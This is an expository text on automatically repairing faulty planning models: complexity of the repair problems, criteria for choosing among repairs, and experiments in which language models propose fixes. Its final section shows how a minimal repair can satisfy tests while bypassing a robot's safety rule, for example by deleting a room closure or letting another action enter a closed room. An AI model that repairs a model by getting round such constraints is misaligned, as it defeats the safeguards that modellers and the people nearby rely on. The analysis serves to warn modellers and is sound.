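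In hierarchical planning, an executable plan is not a solution if no combination of methods produces it. Such a plan can show which steps are missing from the methods. In the earlier medicine example, a correct plan includes picking up the medicine, so the repair has to insert this step somewhere in the methods.

Lin, Höller and Bercher (2024), in *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning*, turn this repair into another hierarchical planning task. The planner chooses which actions to insert and checks that the methods then produce the given plan. If it inserts an action into a method, the action must appear every time the plan uses that method, but the planner counts the insertion as only one change. The approach can insert only single actions, and it does not correct preconditions or effects.

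The approach was tested on tasks from 11 domains, after each action in each method had been given a 30% chance of removal. It found a smallest repair for 62 of 167 tasks, with a limit of 20 minutes per task, but solved none of the 40 tasks in the Hiking and Transport domains. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* (2023), Lin and Bercher had already analysed the complexity of a broader problem, in which the user also lists plans that the hierarchical model must not allow.

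Lutalo and Bercher treat the same repair as correcting a grammar. A method resembles a grammatical rule such as "a sentence consists of a subject and a predicate", the actions are the words, and a plan is a sentence. The given plan is a sentence that the grammar should produce but doesn't, and the repair adds words to the rules. Their program first discards rules that cannot help produce the plan. It then uses a language model to suggest insertions and a parser to check whether the corrected grammar produces the plan.

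The experiments used codes in place of all names, so the language models could not guess from a name like "pick up medicine" where a step belongs. They excluded 11 of the 167 tasks because the plan was still valid in the damaged planning model. Of the remaining 156, OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, repaired 145, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b repaired 140. The earlier approach repaired 57, or 76 with a faster search that does not guarantee a smallest repair.

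The language model does not guarantee a smallest repair either. For the 57 tasks where the smallest repair was known, o4-mini found one of that size in 42 cases, and its repairs had 6% more insertions than the smallest ones on average. Nine of its 11 failures were repairs that did not produce the plan, and the other two used edits that the instructions did not allow. The automatic checks caught all 11. However, a parser can confirm that the repaired methods produce the plan, but not that each new step is in the right method.

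## How hard is it to find a repair?

The difficulty of finding a repair depends mostly on whether the user supplies a plan. A program can check whether a repaired model accepts a given plan by running the plan once. Finding the repair can take far longer, and for one version of the problem no program can always succeed.

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input in the worst case. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so researchers ask whether there is a repair with at most k edits. Lowering k until the answer changes from yes to no gives the size of a smallest repair.

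### The complexity classes

A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. When the user has supplied a plan, a list of k edits is such a proof, because the program can apply the edits and run the plan. The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP can be translated into them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

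The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σᵖ₂, contains questions of the form "is there an X such that every Y meets some condition?" X and Y are short and the condition is easy to check, but there may be exponentially many Ys, so having an X does not by itself give a program a quick way to confirm that the answer is yes.

Planning in a grounded model is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A shortest plan can be extremely long (the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves), but a program can follow it while remembering only the current state.

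NP lies within Σᵖ₂, which lies within PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the three are different, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

### Excuses without a plan

Göbelbecker and colleagues proved that in lifted planning it is undecidable whether an excuse exists if the excuse may add any number of objects. Their proof sketch uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape, which is a row of cells that never runs out. The proof turns any such machine into a planning task:

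1. The actions carry out the machine's rules, and the goal is for the machine to have stopped.
2. The task has no tape, so an excuse has to add objects that serve as cells.
3. The plan must begin with an action that checks that the cells are empty and form a proper row. This prevents an excuse from adding a tape with something useful already written on it.

If the machine stops, it has used only finitely many cells, so an excuse that adds enough new objects exists. If it never stops, no number of cells is enough. An algorithm that could always determine whether an excuse exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

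A program could still try excuses with no new objects, then with one, then with two, and so on. It would eventually find an excuse if one exists, but otherwise it would run forever.

Göbelbecker and colleagues considered excuses with unlimited new objects unintuitive. If the number of new objects is at most polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether an excuse exists is exactly as hard as planning. It is therefore PSPACE-complete for grounded tasks and EXPSPACE-complete for lifted ones, where EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The proof translates each problem into the other.

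To translate planning into excuses, take any task Π and add a new fact to the preconditions of every action, for example "the power is on". No action can change this fact. Then make two versions of the task, Π′ with the power off at the start and Π″ with the power on. Π has a plan if and only if Π′ has an excuse and Π″ has none. (This assumes that the goal is not already true at the start, which is easy to check.)

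- If Π has a plan, turning on the power is an excuse for Π′. Π″ is already solvable, so by definition it has no excuse.
- If Π has no plan, neither does Π″. Any excuse for Π″ becomes an excuse for Π′ if it also turns on the power, and the reverse works too. Either both versions have an excuse or neither does.

The hospital task shows why one version is not enough. With the power off, the original task has no plan, and "the power is on and the corridor is open" is an excuse. With the power on, "the corridor is open" is also an excuse, so the power was not the only obstacle.

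In the other direction, a program can use a planner to decide whether an excuse exists. It first checks that the task is unsolvable. It then tries every possible new initial state, including those with new objects, and uses the planner to check whether the changed task has a plan. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory, and the program can reuse the same memory for each state. The result is the same for acceptable, good and perfect excuses because there are only finitely many possible initial states, so if any excuse exists, a perfect one does too.

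### Removing variables or editing actions without a plan

Welt and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether removing at most k variables makes a task solvable. To show that this is at least as hard as planning, they take any task Π and add three things:

- a variable x, which starts at 0 and which no action can change
- a variable y, which starts at 0 and must be 1 in the goal
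- an action that requires x to be 1 and sets y to 1

The new task is unsolvable because x is never 1, so y can never become 1. Removing y is not allowed because it belongs to the goal. Only removing x makes y achievable, because the new action then has no precondition. With k = 1, the answer is therefore "yes" exactly when Π has a plan.

Finding a repair is hard because it is hard to tell whether the remaining task has a plan, not because of the number of possible repairs. With k = 1, there are no more candidates than variables, so a program could easily try them all.

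Deciding whether at most k edits to preconditions and effects can make a grounded task solvable is also PSPACE-complete. This follows from the results on such repairs in Sheng and Bercher (2026), *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*. If k is 0, the question is whether the task already has a plan.

### What a supplied plan makes easier

If the user supplies a plan that should work and only the initial state may change, one pass through the plan can find the smallest change. When an action needs a fact to have a certain value and no earlier action has set it, the fact must have that value in the initial state. If earlier actions have left it with the wrong value, no change to the initial state can make the plan work.

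Repairing the actions is harder. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher consider grounded actions without negative preconditions. A repair can remove preconditions or negative effects, or add positive effects. Deciding whether k edits are enough is in NP because a smallest repair has at most polynomially many edits.

Some versions of the problem are in P. If the repair can only remove preconditions, the program runs the plan and removes each unmet precondition. If the repair can only remove negative effects, then for each unmet precondition the program removes every effect that made the fact false since it was last true.

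Each failure involves an action that makes a fact false and a later action that needs it. If the repair can remove both negative effects and preconditions, it must remove at least one of the two that conflict. Finding the fewest removals that resolve every such pair is a vertex cover problem. Vertex cover is NP-complete in general, but this case can be solved in polynomial time because every pair joins a negative effect to a precondition, which makes the graph bipartite.

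Adding positive effects makes the problem NP-complete. Suppose a hospital robot must be clean for each of six visits. It starts out dirty, and every visit makes it dirty again. Between visits it charges, unloads or restocks, but the model has no action that makes it clean:

```
charge   unload    visit-1
charge   unload    visit-2
         unload    visit-3
charge   restock   visit-4
charge   restock   visit-5
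         restock   visit-6
```

The edit that makes the most visits possible may not belong to the smallest repair. Adding "the robot is clean" to the effects of charge makes four visits possible, more than adding it to either of the other actions. But visits 3 and 6 then require two more edits, for a total of three. The smallest repair instead adds the effect to unload and restock, which takes only two edits.

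This is the set cover problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Each action stands for the set of visits that come right after it. Lin and Bercher show that any set cover problem can be written as a plan like this one.

In the example, allowing other edits does not help, since removing the precondition from each visit would take six edits. To make sure that such edits never help, Lin and Bercher add many actions with the same precondition. Removing the precondition from all of them would then take more than k edits, while one new effect can still satisfy it for all of them. A similar construction ensures that removing negative effects does not help either.

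Finding a repair is NP-complete if the repair can add positive effects, and in P otherwise. But repairs without new positive effects cannot restore a forgotten one. In the Barman example, where clean-shot no longer makes the glass clean, such repairs could only let the robot use dirty glasses or stop glasses from getting dirty.

### Negative plans and lifted models

Negative plans, which must fail in the repaired model, do not move the repair problem to a higher complexity class when the model is grounded, because a program can check that a plan fails by running it. Lin and colleagues proved that repair is also NP-complete when the user supplies only negative plans.

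The proof uses a single action that has no preconditions and achieves the goal. The user reports several situations in which this action should have failed. For each situation, the repaired preconditions must include at least one fact that was false there. A smallest repair is therefore a smallest hitting set for the lists of false facts, and finding one is NP-complete.

For lifted models, the exact complexity is unknown. Lin and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and that it is in NEXPTIME. NEXPTIME is a much larger class, which allows exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them.

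The gap arises because an action's parameters can fill a predicate's arguments in many ways. If an action has n parameters and a predicate has m arguments, all of the same type, there are nᵐ ways. For move(x, y) and the two-argument predicate connected, there are four, but for an action with ten parameters and a predicate with ten arguments, there are ten billion. A smallest repair might then be too long to write down in polynomial time. In practice, most predicates have only a few arguments. If the number of arguments per predicate has a fixed limit, the number of possible edits is polynomial and the problem should be in NP again.

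### Hierarchical models

In hierarchical planning, the repair may have to change the methods so that they produce the given plan. Lin and Bercher showed that this is NP-complete for methods whose steps have a fixed order, whether the repair adds actions, removes them or does both.

Finding a repair for a hierarchical model is NP-complete, even without a limit on the number of edits, whereas finding some repair for a classical model is usually trivial. The hierarchical problem is harder because a change to a method applies everywhere the plan uses that method, so an edit that helps in one place can do harm in another.

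The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the user also states which methods should produce the plan, each of these methods breaks down a different task, and the initial list of tasks contains no ready-made actions. An edit to one method then affects only one part of the plan, and the problem is the same as finding the fewest insertions and deletions that turn one string of letters into another.

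In their later paper on hierarchical models, Lin and Bercher allow methods that leave the order of some steps open. They identify three things that a program may have to work out:

- which methods produce the plan
- which step of those methods each action in the plan corresponds to
- which method a missing action belongs to

Matching actions to steps is hard because a plan can contain the same action many times. Lin and Bercher proved that deciding whether a sequence of actions fits a set of partially ordered steps is NP-complete. Even if the user supplies both the methods and the matching, the repair problem remains NP-complete when the repair may add actions. It is in P if the repair only removes actions or ordering constraints.

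Negative plans may make these models harder to repair, because confirming that a model excludes a plan requires ruling out every way the methods could produce it. Lin and Bercher show that the repair problem with both positive and negative plans is NP-hard and in Σᵖ₂, but its exact complexity class is open. If all steps have a fixed order, a parser can check a plan in polynomial time, so negative plans should not cause this difficulty.

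### Making a plan optimal

Sometimes a plan must be optimal (the shortest available), not just possible. Model reconciliation requires this. It is a method for explaining a robot's plan to someone with a mistaken model of the robot or its surroundings. The explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, all true in the robot's model, that make the plan optimal in the person's model too.

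For example, suppose the hospital does have a door from the lobby to the lift, and the robot reaches the ward through the lift in two moves. A visitor who believes that a door leads straight from the lobby to the ward will think this is a detour. The robot only has to explain that this door doesn't exist. It doesn't need to mention that the corridor is closed, because the route through the corridor would also take two moves.

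An explanation always exists, since the robot can list every difference between the two models. Deciding whether k corrections are enough is harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) proves that this problem is Σᵖ₂-complete. It has the typical form of that class, because there must be a set of k corrections for which every shorter sequence of actions fails.

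The hardness proof starts from logical formulas with two groups of variables, X and Y, and asks whether some choice of values for X makes the formula true for every choice of values for Y. It turns each formula into a reconciliation problem in which the corrections set the values of X and each possible shorter plan assigns values to Y. A shorter plan succeeds only if its values make the formula false.

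If the classes differ, as most researchers believe, this is harder than making the same plan merely valid. It is still easier than planning in general, because the given plan limits the length of the alternatives a program has to consider.

### Checking the plans that nobody listed

A list of plans cannot express a requirement such as "whenever the robot picks something up, it eventually puts it down", because infinitely many plans may be relevant. Sheng and Bercher therefore describe plans with patterns written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Gigante and colleagues use a similar logic to describe patterns of states.

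The next table shows how the complexity of finding a repair with at most k edits depends on the requirement. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

| Requirement | List of plans | Pattern with limited length | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every matching sequence is a plan | NP | Σᵖ₂ | PSPACE |
| No matching sequence is a plan | NP | Σᵖ₂ | PSPACE |
| At least one matching sequence is a plan | NP | NP | PSPACE |
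| Every plan matches | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

A short pattern can describe exponentially many sequences, for example all sequences of 20 actions that never inspect the same room twice in a row. If all of them must be plans, the problem is to decide whether some repair makes every matching sequence a plan, which is the form of Σᵖ₂. If only one has to be a plan, that sequence and the repair are a short proof, so the problem stays in NP.

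The last requirement is hard even with a simple list, because it concerns every plan that the repaired model allows. If the list is empty, the repaired model must have no plan, and checking this is as hard as planning.

The same difficulty arises when a modeller wants a repair to add plans without losing any old ones. Bercher and colleagues suggest this as a possible requirement but warn that comparing two sets of plans can take a great deal of computation. The plans of a classical task form a regular language, and checking whether one regular language contains another is PSPACE-complete in general.

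One can compare the original and repaired models by running them side by side and searching for a sequence that reaches the goal in the original but not in the repaired model. This search is a planning problem with about twice as many facts as the original. If the search finds no such sequence, every old plan still works.

An unsolvable task has no plans, so a repair cannot remove any. Comparing the plans before and after a repair matters for the other tasks that share the domain model.

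Some repairs also need no check. Removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. If the model has no negative preconditions, adding positive effects or removing negative ones is safe too, since no action or goal requires a fact to be false. The hospital model has a negative precondition, "y is not closed", so a repair that made some action close a room could break plans that used to work.

Comparing the plans of two hierarchical models can be undecidable. When the steps have a fixed order, each model's plans form a context-free language. Bercher and colleagues note, for example, that no algorithm can always decide whether two such languages share infinitely many sequences.

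### What the classes mean in practice

The following table brings together the main results. Unless it states otherwise, the models are grounded and not hierarchical.

| Problem | Input besides the model and task | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an excuse with unlimited new objects? (lifted) | none | undecidable |
| Is there an excuse with polynomially many new objects? | none | PSPACE-complete |
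| Can removing k variables make the task solvable? | none | PSPACE-complete |
| Can k edits to the actions make the task solvable? | none | PSPACE-complete |
| Can k removals of preconditions or negative effects make a plan work? | positive plan | P |
| Can k edits make a plan work, including new positive effects? | positive plan | NP-complete |
| Can k edits make the listed plans work or fail as required? | negative plans, with or without positive ones | NP-complete |
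| The same for lifted models | negative plans, with or without positive ones | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Can changes to the methods produce the plans? (hierarchical) | positive plans | NP-complete |
| The same with plans to exclude (hierarchical, partially ordered) | positive and negative plans | NP-hard, in Σᵖ₂ |
| Can k corrections make a plan optimal? | plan and the robot's true model | Σᵖ₂-complete |
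| Does a repair keep every old plan? | repaired model | PSPACE-complete |

These complexity classes describe the worst case, and many inputs are much easier. Planners solve many large tasks quickly, even though planning is PSPACE-complete. Repair with a given plan is NP-complete, but Lin and colleagues found smallest repairs within a second for all but one of the flawed domains in their benchmark set.

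Knowing a problem's complexity class also helps in choosing a tool. Constraint solvers suit problems in NP, and Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot used one for repair with a given plan. For model reconciliation, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest solvers for logical formulas that contain "for some" and "for every". Bercher and colleagues note that the 2024 method for repairing hierarchical models turns a problem in NP into a hierarchical planning task, a kind of problem that is much harder in general. This may be one reason the method left most of its test tasks unsolved.

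Checking a guess is fast for problems in NP, so these problems also suit programs that guess well but make mistakes, such as the language models in Lutalo and Bercher's experiments.

Repair is easier when a plan is supplied, because a program can test each repair by running the plan. Otherwise, it may have to solve a whole planning task to test a single repair. The running time still depends on the plan's length, so a billion-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi would take a long time to check even once. A planner using the faulty model cannot produce the plan, because the plan does not work in that model. It has to come from another source, such as a nurse who has watched the robot reach the ward.

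## How should one choose among repairs that all work?

Eight different single changes make the hospital task solvable, even without moving the robot's starting position. Three change the initial state and five edit the action schemas:

| Change | What it would mean in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Delete closed(corridor) | The corridor is open. |
| Add connected(lobby, lift) | A door leads from the lobby to the lift. |
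| Add connected(lobby, ward) | A door leads from the lobby straight to the ward. |
| Remove "y is not closed" from move | Robots may enter closed rooms. |
| Remove "x and y are connected" from move | Robots can go through walls. |
| Remove "the robot is in x" from move | A robot can leave a room that it is not in. |
| Make inspect open y | Inspecting a room reopens it. |
| Make inspect put the robot in y | Inspecting a room moves the robot there. |

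A person would immediately reject several of these, but a program that counts edits treats all eight as equally good. Example plans would rule out some of them, but Lin and colleagues point out that several smallest repairs can satisfy the same positive and negative plans, and only one restores the correct domain. The program then needs another rule for choosing, and every such rule rests on an assumption about how errors arise.

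### What the rules assume

Counting edits has a simple justification in probability. Suppose there are n possible edits, and each has the same probability p of being needed to correct the model, independently of the others. The probability that a particular set of k edits is exactly the right repair is

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If p is less than one half, this probability falls as k grows, so the smallest repair that passes the tests is also the most probable. The rule therefore assumes that errors are rare, independent and equally likely everywhere in the model.

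Weighted costs drop the last assumption. If each edit has its own probability p, the most probable repair is the one with the lowest total cost when every edit costs

log((1 − p) / p)

With natural logarithms, an edit with a probability of 1 in 100 has a cost of 4.60, and one with a probability of 1 in 10 has a cost of 2.20. Two of the likelier edits have a total cost of 4.40, so they rank ahead of the single unlikely one. The probabilities are hard to know, and researchers set the costs in the excuse and missing-effect methods by hand.

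One can also choose the repaired model most similar to the old one. Bercher and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal to compare planning models by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. Like counting edits, this compares how the models are written, but one can also compare which plans they allow. Adding a connection between the lobby and the lift affects only tasks in which a robot could use it, while removing "y is not closed" from move affects every task with a closed room. Both are single edits, but the new connection changes far less of the model's behaviour. Comparing plans assumes that the old model was mostly right about which plans work.

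### For and against the smallest repair

Lin and colleagues prefer the smallest repair because it preserves as much of the given domain as possible. This makes most sense when the model already solves many tasks, since it then captures much of what the modeller intended. A short list of edits is also easier to review, and a program can count edits without any information about what the model represents.

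However, the smallest repair may not be the correct one. Suppose that inspecting a room and ventilating it should each reopen it, but the modeller forgot both effects. Restoring them takes two edits, but the same example plans also work after a single edit that removes the precondition "y is not closed" from move.

The number of edits also depends on how the modeller wrote the model. Letting robots into closed rooms takes one edit to the move schema but sixteen in the grounded model, one for each ground move. Bercher and colleagues conclude that the number of edits is easy to evaluate and minimise, but minimising it may not give the most desirable model. They say research on better measures is still at an early stage.

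### Asking a language model which edits are likely

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about taxis, kitchens and hospitals, so they might be able to estimate which edits are plausible. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, an early study of this idea, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) call a repair sound if it meets the formal requirement, such as making the task solvable. They want the sound repair that is most probable given the old model and the purpose of the repair.

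The choice depends on whether the repair is meant to correct a mistaken description or propose a change to the world. In the hospital, it is fairly likely that the map omits a door by mistake, but building a new door would be expensive. Reopening the corridor might be easy, but the map is probably correct to list it as closed. Caglar and colleagues wrote their prompts for changes to the world.

They used five domains and decided in advance which changes were reasonable. In one domain, walls, chairs and tables block a cleaning robot's path, and only moving the chairs and tables counts as reasonable. In another, a new bus or taxi service is reasonable only between neighbouring cities. They started with solvable tasks and deleted one to four facts from the initial state, so every task had at least one reasonable repair. Repairs could change only the initial state. In a second version of the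 experiment, the repair also had to make a given plan work.

The study compared three ways of using a language model:

- The model proposes a repair on its own.
- The model ranks up to 20 edits, and a search program then looks for a sound repair that uses the highest-ranked ones.
- The search program collects sound repairs, and the model chooses one.

When the model ranks the edits first, the search program gives each edit a higher cost than all the edits ranked above it combined, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. It therefore chooses the top three edits together over the fourth alone, whereas a search that minimised the number of edits would choose the fourth.

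The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4, the stronger of the two models tested. The figures in the last row are sums over the five domains, because the published totals do not match the results by domain.

| Method | Unsolvable tasks (564): sound / reasonable | Tasks with a given plan (563): sound / reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 399 / 136 | 493 / 264 |
| GPT-4 ranks edits before the search | 270 / 56 | 375 / 278 |
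| GPT-4 chooses after the search | 464 / 81 | 258 / 164 |

On its own, GPT-4 made 71% of the unsolvable tasks solvable, but only about a third of those repairs were reasonable. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo found nine reasonable repairs in 484 tasks. Caglar and colleagues had expected the model to be better at judging plausibility than at finding sound repairs, and were surprised by how well GPT-4 did at finding them.

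They had also expected the combinations with a search program to do better than the language model alone. Both combinations guarantee that any repair they return is sound, but they often returned none. The search could run out of time or memory, or the 20 ranked edits might not be enough to solve the task. When GPT-4 chose after the search, the results may also have suffered because the program stopped before listing every sound repair, so the reasonable one may have been missing.

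The results with a given plan look better, but these tasks did not require a language model, since one pass through the plan finds the smallest change to the initial state. Here that change only restores facts the researchers had deleted, so it should always be reasonable. The unsolvable tasks are a better test of plausibility, because the facts alone do not determine which route the plan should take.

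### Passing the tests and finding the errors

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested much newer language models on faulty actions. They used 12 of the 15 damaged domains that Lin and colleagues had created for their method, which uses positive and negative plans. They left out two older versions of domains already in the set, and Mprime, which uses deliberately misleading names.

Each language model received either the prompt described earlier, which gave it only the damaged domain and its names to work from, or a prompt that also included the positive and negative plans. In both cases, the model's edits were final, and no solver corrected them.

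The researchers compared the suggested edits P with the correct edits G, the ones that undo the damage:

- precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, the share of suggested edits that are correct
- recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|, the share of correct edits that the repair includes
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The researchers also measured the share of example plans that the repaired domain handled correctly.

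These measures can disagree, as the earlier hospital example with two missing effects shows. The test is the nurse's plan to reach the ward through the corridor.

| Repair | Precision | Recall | F1 | Does the plan work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make move put the robot in y, and make inspect open y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Make move put the robot in y, and remove "y is not closed" from move | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
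| Make move put the robot in y | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | no |

The last repair contains no mistakes and has a higher F1 than the second, but the robot still cannot enter the corridor. A language model could easily produce this repair, because the name "move" suggests what the action should do, while the name "inspect" doesn't suggest that the action opens a room. A solver could just as easily return the second repair, which passes the test and has no more edits than the correct one.

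The experiments show the same pattern. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight models from 2026, so anyone can download them. "High" refers to a setting for more extensive reasoning.

| Method | Plans in prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | – | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | no | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 50% |
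| GLM 5.2 | no | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 85% |
| GLM 5.2, high | no | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, high | yes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | yes | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92% |

The symbolic method, which uses hitting sets, passes every test by design but finds fewer than half the errors. Its recall is low partly because it minimises the number of edits. The correct repair also passes every test, so the smallest repair never has more edits than the correct one. Recall therefore cannot exceed precision, and it is lower whenever the smallest repair has fewer edits than the correct one.

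GLM 5.2 found about twice as many of the errors without seeing any test plans. The best model from 2025 had an F1 of 0.53, and the best from 2026 reached 0.85 with the same prompt and default settings. In a 2025 workshop paper, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher reported an F1 of 0.46 for GPT-4o with a longer prompt that included an example and asked for explicit reasoning.

But GLM 5.2's repair with the highest F1 failed 18% of the tests on average. In Thoughtful, a solitaire card game, it passed only one of 17 tests. The positive plans for this domain have 135 actions on average, so one remaining error in a common action can make nearly all of them fail. The symbolic method's repair passed all 17 tests but corrected only 16% of the errors.

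Including the plans in the prompt did not raise the best F1. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that long plans are hard to reason about together and can exceed the amount of text a model can process. The plans did help DeepSeek V4 Pro pass more tests when it used more reasoning. Its average of 92% includes 6% in Thoughtful, so it passed almost every test in the other 11 domains. A modeller could not know in advance which domain would be the exception, but would find out immediately by running the plans.

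These results may not carry over to a model of a particular hospital. The correct versions of the competition domains are public, so the language models may have memorised some of them. The errors were also random, and an arbitrary extra precondition may be easier to spot from the names than a mistake that seemed sensible to the person who made it. Each language model had only one run per domain, so small differences between the scores could be due to chance.

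### Combining language models with solvers

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose using a language model to rank or filter the possible edits, and then a symbolic solver to guarantee that the repair passes the tests. They have not yet built such a system for faulty actions.

One way to do this would be to turn the ranking into costs and have the solver find the hitting set with the lowest total cost instead of the fewest edits. This would settle many ties in favour of plausible edits. If all the costs were positive, however, the solver would still leave out any edit that the tests did not require, so many errors would remain. Setting the costs with the probability formula could remedy this, because an edit with a probability above one half then has a negative cost. The most probable repair includes such an edit even if no test requires it, as long as it does not make a test fail.

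A simpler version would apply the language model's edits first and use the symbolic method to correct whatever still fails. In Thoughtful, the solver might need only a few more edits. It would also have to be able to undo the language model's mistakes.

Some existing systems combine language models and symbolic methods in other ways. Lutalo and Bercher combined them to repair hierarchical models, but those models had codes in place of all names, so the language model could not use plausibility to choose between repairs. They consider it promising to add everyday knowledge and a loop in which symbolic methods improve the language model's suggestions.

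Bercher and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Chen and colleagues in which a language model works out why a plan failed and updates the preconditions. The system can also add objects and predicates, so in principle it could introduce a predicate for whether a cup is full, which the hitting-set method cannot do. It does not look for the smallest repair.

Caglar and colleagues suggest checking a language model's repairs with a plan validator, a program that tests whether a plan works. In their experiment with unsolvable tasks, a soundness check would have caught GPT-4's 165 failed repairs, but it would have accepted 263 others that were sound but unreasonable. A repair that seems reasonable to a language model may still be unsafe.

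### Keeping several repairs

A robot may not need to settle on one repair before it acts. If every remaining repair allows the route through the lift, the robot can take it without knowing which repair is correct. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) studies how a controller can use several compatible repairs at once.

One experiment used 24 simulated devices with two stages each. Each stage accepts some combinations of four on/off settings and rejects others according to a hidden rule, which works like an action's precondition. The controller starts with six observations of each stage, and several rules usually fit them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed one rule for each of the 48 stages and got 16 exactly right.

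For each task, the controller can try one of four pairs of settings or use a backup that always works and costs 8. If it tries a pair and either stage rejects its setting, it has to pay for the backup as well. The expected cost of trying a pair is

c_A + p_A c_B + 8(1 − p_A p_B)

Here c_A and c_B are the costs of running the two stages, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the stages accept their settings. Each probability is the total weight of the rules that predict acceptance.

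Hwang and Won compared a controller that treated GPT-6 Astra's rule as certain with one that gave it half the weight and divided the other half equally among all compatible rules. The second controller's total cost over 1,536 tasks was 2.14% lower, but the results varied by device: its cost was lower on eight, equal on seven and higher on nine.

Keeping the alternatives also lets the controller work out when a test is worth running. A test can help only if its result could change the controller's choice. In one task, the two stages cost 1.5 and 1.75 to run. The first was about 97% likely to accept its setting and the second 28%, so the expected cost of trying them was 9.04, and the backup was better at 8. Testing the second stage cost 1. If it accepted, the expected cost of running the stages would fall to 3.41, and otherwise the controller could still use the backup. The expected cost with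 the test was therefore 7.72, slightly less than using the backup immediately. The stage did accept, and the task cost 4.25 in total, including the test.

Tests costing 0.25 reduced the total for the mixed weighting by a further 7.83%. But when Hwang and Won also included the cost of resetting and preparing the device, testing no longer reduced the total on separate tasks. The simulations were also favourable because a backup was always available and there were few enough possible rules to list them all. A realistic planning domain can have far too many compatible repairs to list.

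When each device had to complete 64 tasks in a row, the controllers could also learn from ordinary work. Among controllers that favoured GPT-6 Astra's rule, the lowest total cost, including tests, was 8,069.25. A controller that weighted all compatible rules equally and ran no tests had a lower total cost, 7,959.50. It used the backup less often and so observed more of the devices' behaviour. It detected 30 of GPT-6 Astra's 32 wrong rules, while the controller that favoured those rules detected only 16 when it also ran no tests.

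## When does a repair rewrite a safety rule?

The hospital robot cannot reach the ward because the corridor is closed and the map has no door from the lobby to the lift. Any one of five edits would give it a plan. The table shows how each edit affects the rule against entering closed rooms, which the modeller wrote as a precondition of the `move` action.

| Edit | Robot's route afterwards | Changes the rule's wording? | Changes which rooms count as closed? |
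|---|---|---|---|
| Add connected(lobby, lift) | lobby, lift, ward | no | no |
| Delete closed(corridor) from the initial state | lobby, corridor, ward | no | yes |
| Remove "y is not closed" from move | lobby, corridor, ward | yes | no |
| Make inspect open y | the same, after inspecting the corridor | no | yes |
| Remove the predicate "closed" from the whole model | lobby, corridor, ward | yes | yes |

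Each row counts as one edit if removing a predicate is a single operation, so a search for the smallest repair cannot separate them. (Welt and colleagues' narrower method would remove only the variable for the corridor.)

Suppose staff closed the corridor to disinfect it. Only the new connection keeps the robot out. The other four edits send it through the corridor, three of them with the same plan. If staff instead reopened the corridor this morning and forgot to update the list of closures, deleting closed(corridor) is the right correction. Removing the condition from move would also get the robot to the ward today, but that edit applies to every task that shares the domain model, so tomorrow the robot could drive into another room that really is closed.

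The planning task is identical in both situations. Nothing in it records why the corridor is on the list.

### Protecting the wording of the rule

An obvious precaution is to forbid edits to the rule itself. Lin and colleagues' method lets a user forbid particular edits, so the modeller could lock the condition "y is not closed" in move. A program then could not remove the condition. It also could not remove the predicate, because removing the predicate would also remove the condition.

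Locking the condition does not prevent a program from deleting closed(corridor) or from making an inspection open the room. Both edits leave the condition as the modeller wrote it. The condition is true when the robot moves, because by then the model no longer lists the corridor as closed. The plan would also satisfy a separate PDDL3 constraint that the robot must never be in a closed room.

The modeller could also lock the closures by forbidding any edit that deletes one from the initial state or lets an action delete one. Even then, a repair could make inspect put the robot in the room it inspects. The robot could then enter the closed corridor without using move, the only action that has the rule as a precondition. The PDDL3 constraint would exclude such a plan, since the corridor would still count as closed. Locking the closures would also prevent a program from removing one that staff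 had ended but left on the list.

Some safety rules are expressed only by leaving a fact out of the model, so there is no text to protect from edits. If the hospital keeps robots out of the lift by omitting connected(lobby, lift) from the initial state, the omission looks just like an oversight. Adding the connection would then break a rule, even though it seems the safest of the five edits.

Costs, such as Gragera and colleagues' penalty on deleting facts, give weaker protection because the planner will still remove an obstacle if the alternatives cost more.

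### Why a good excuse may be a permission

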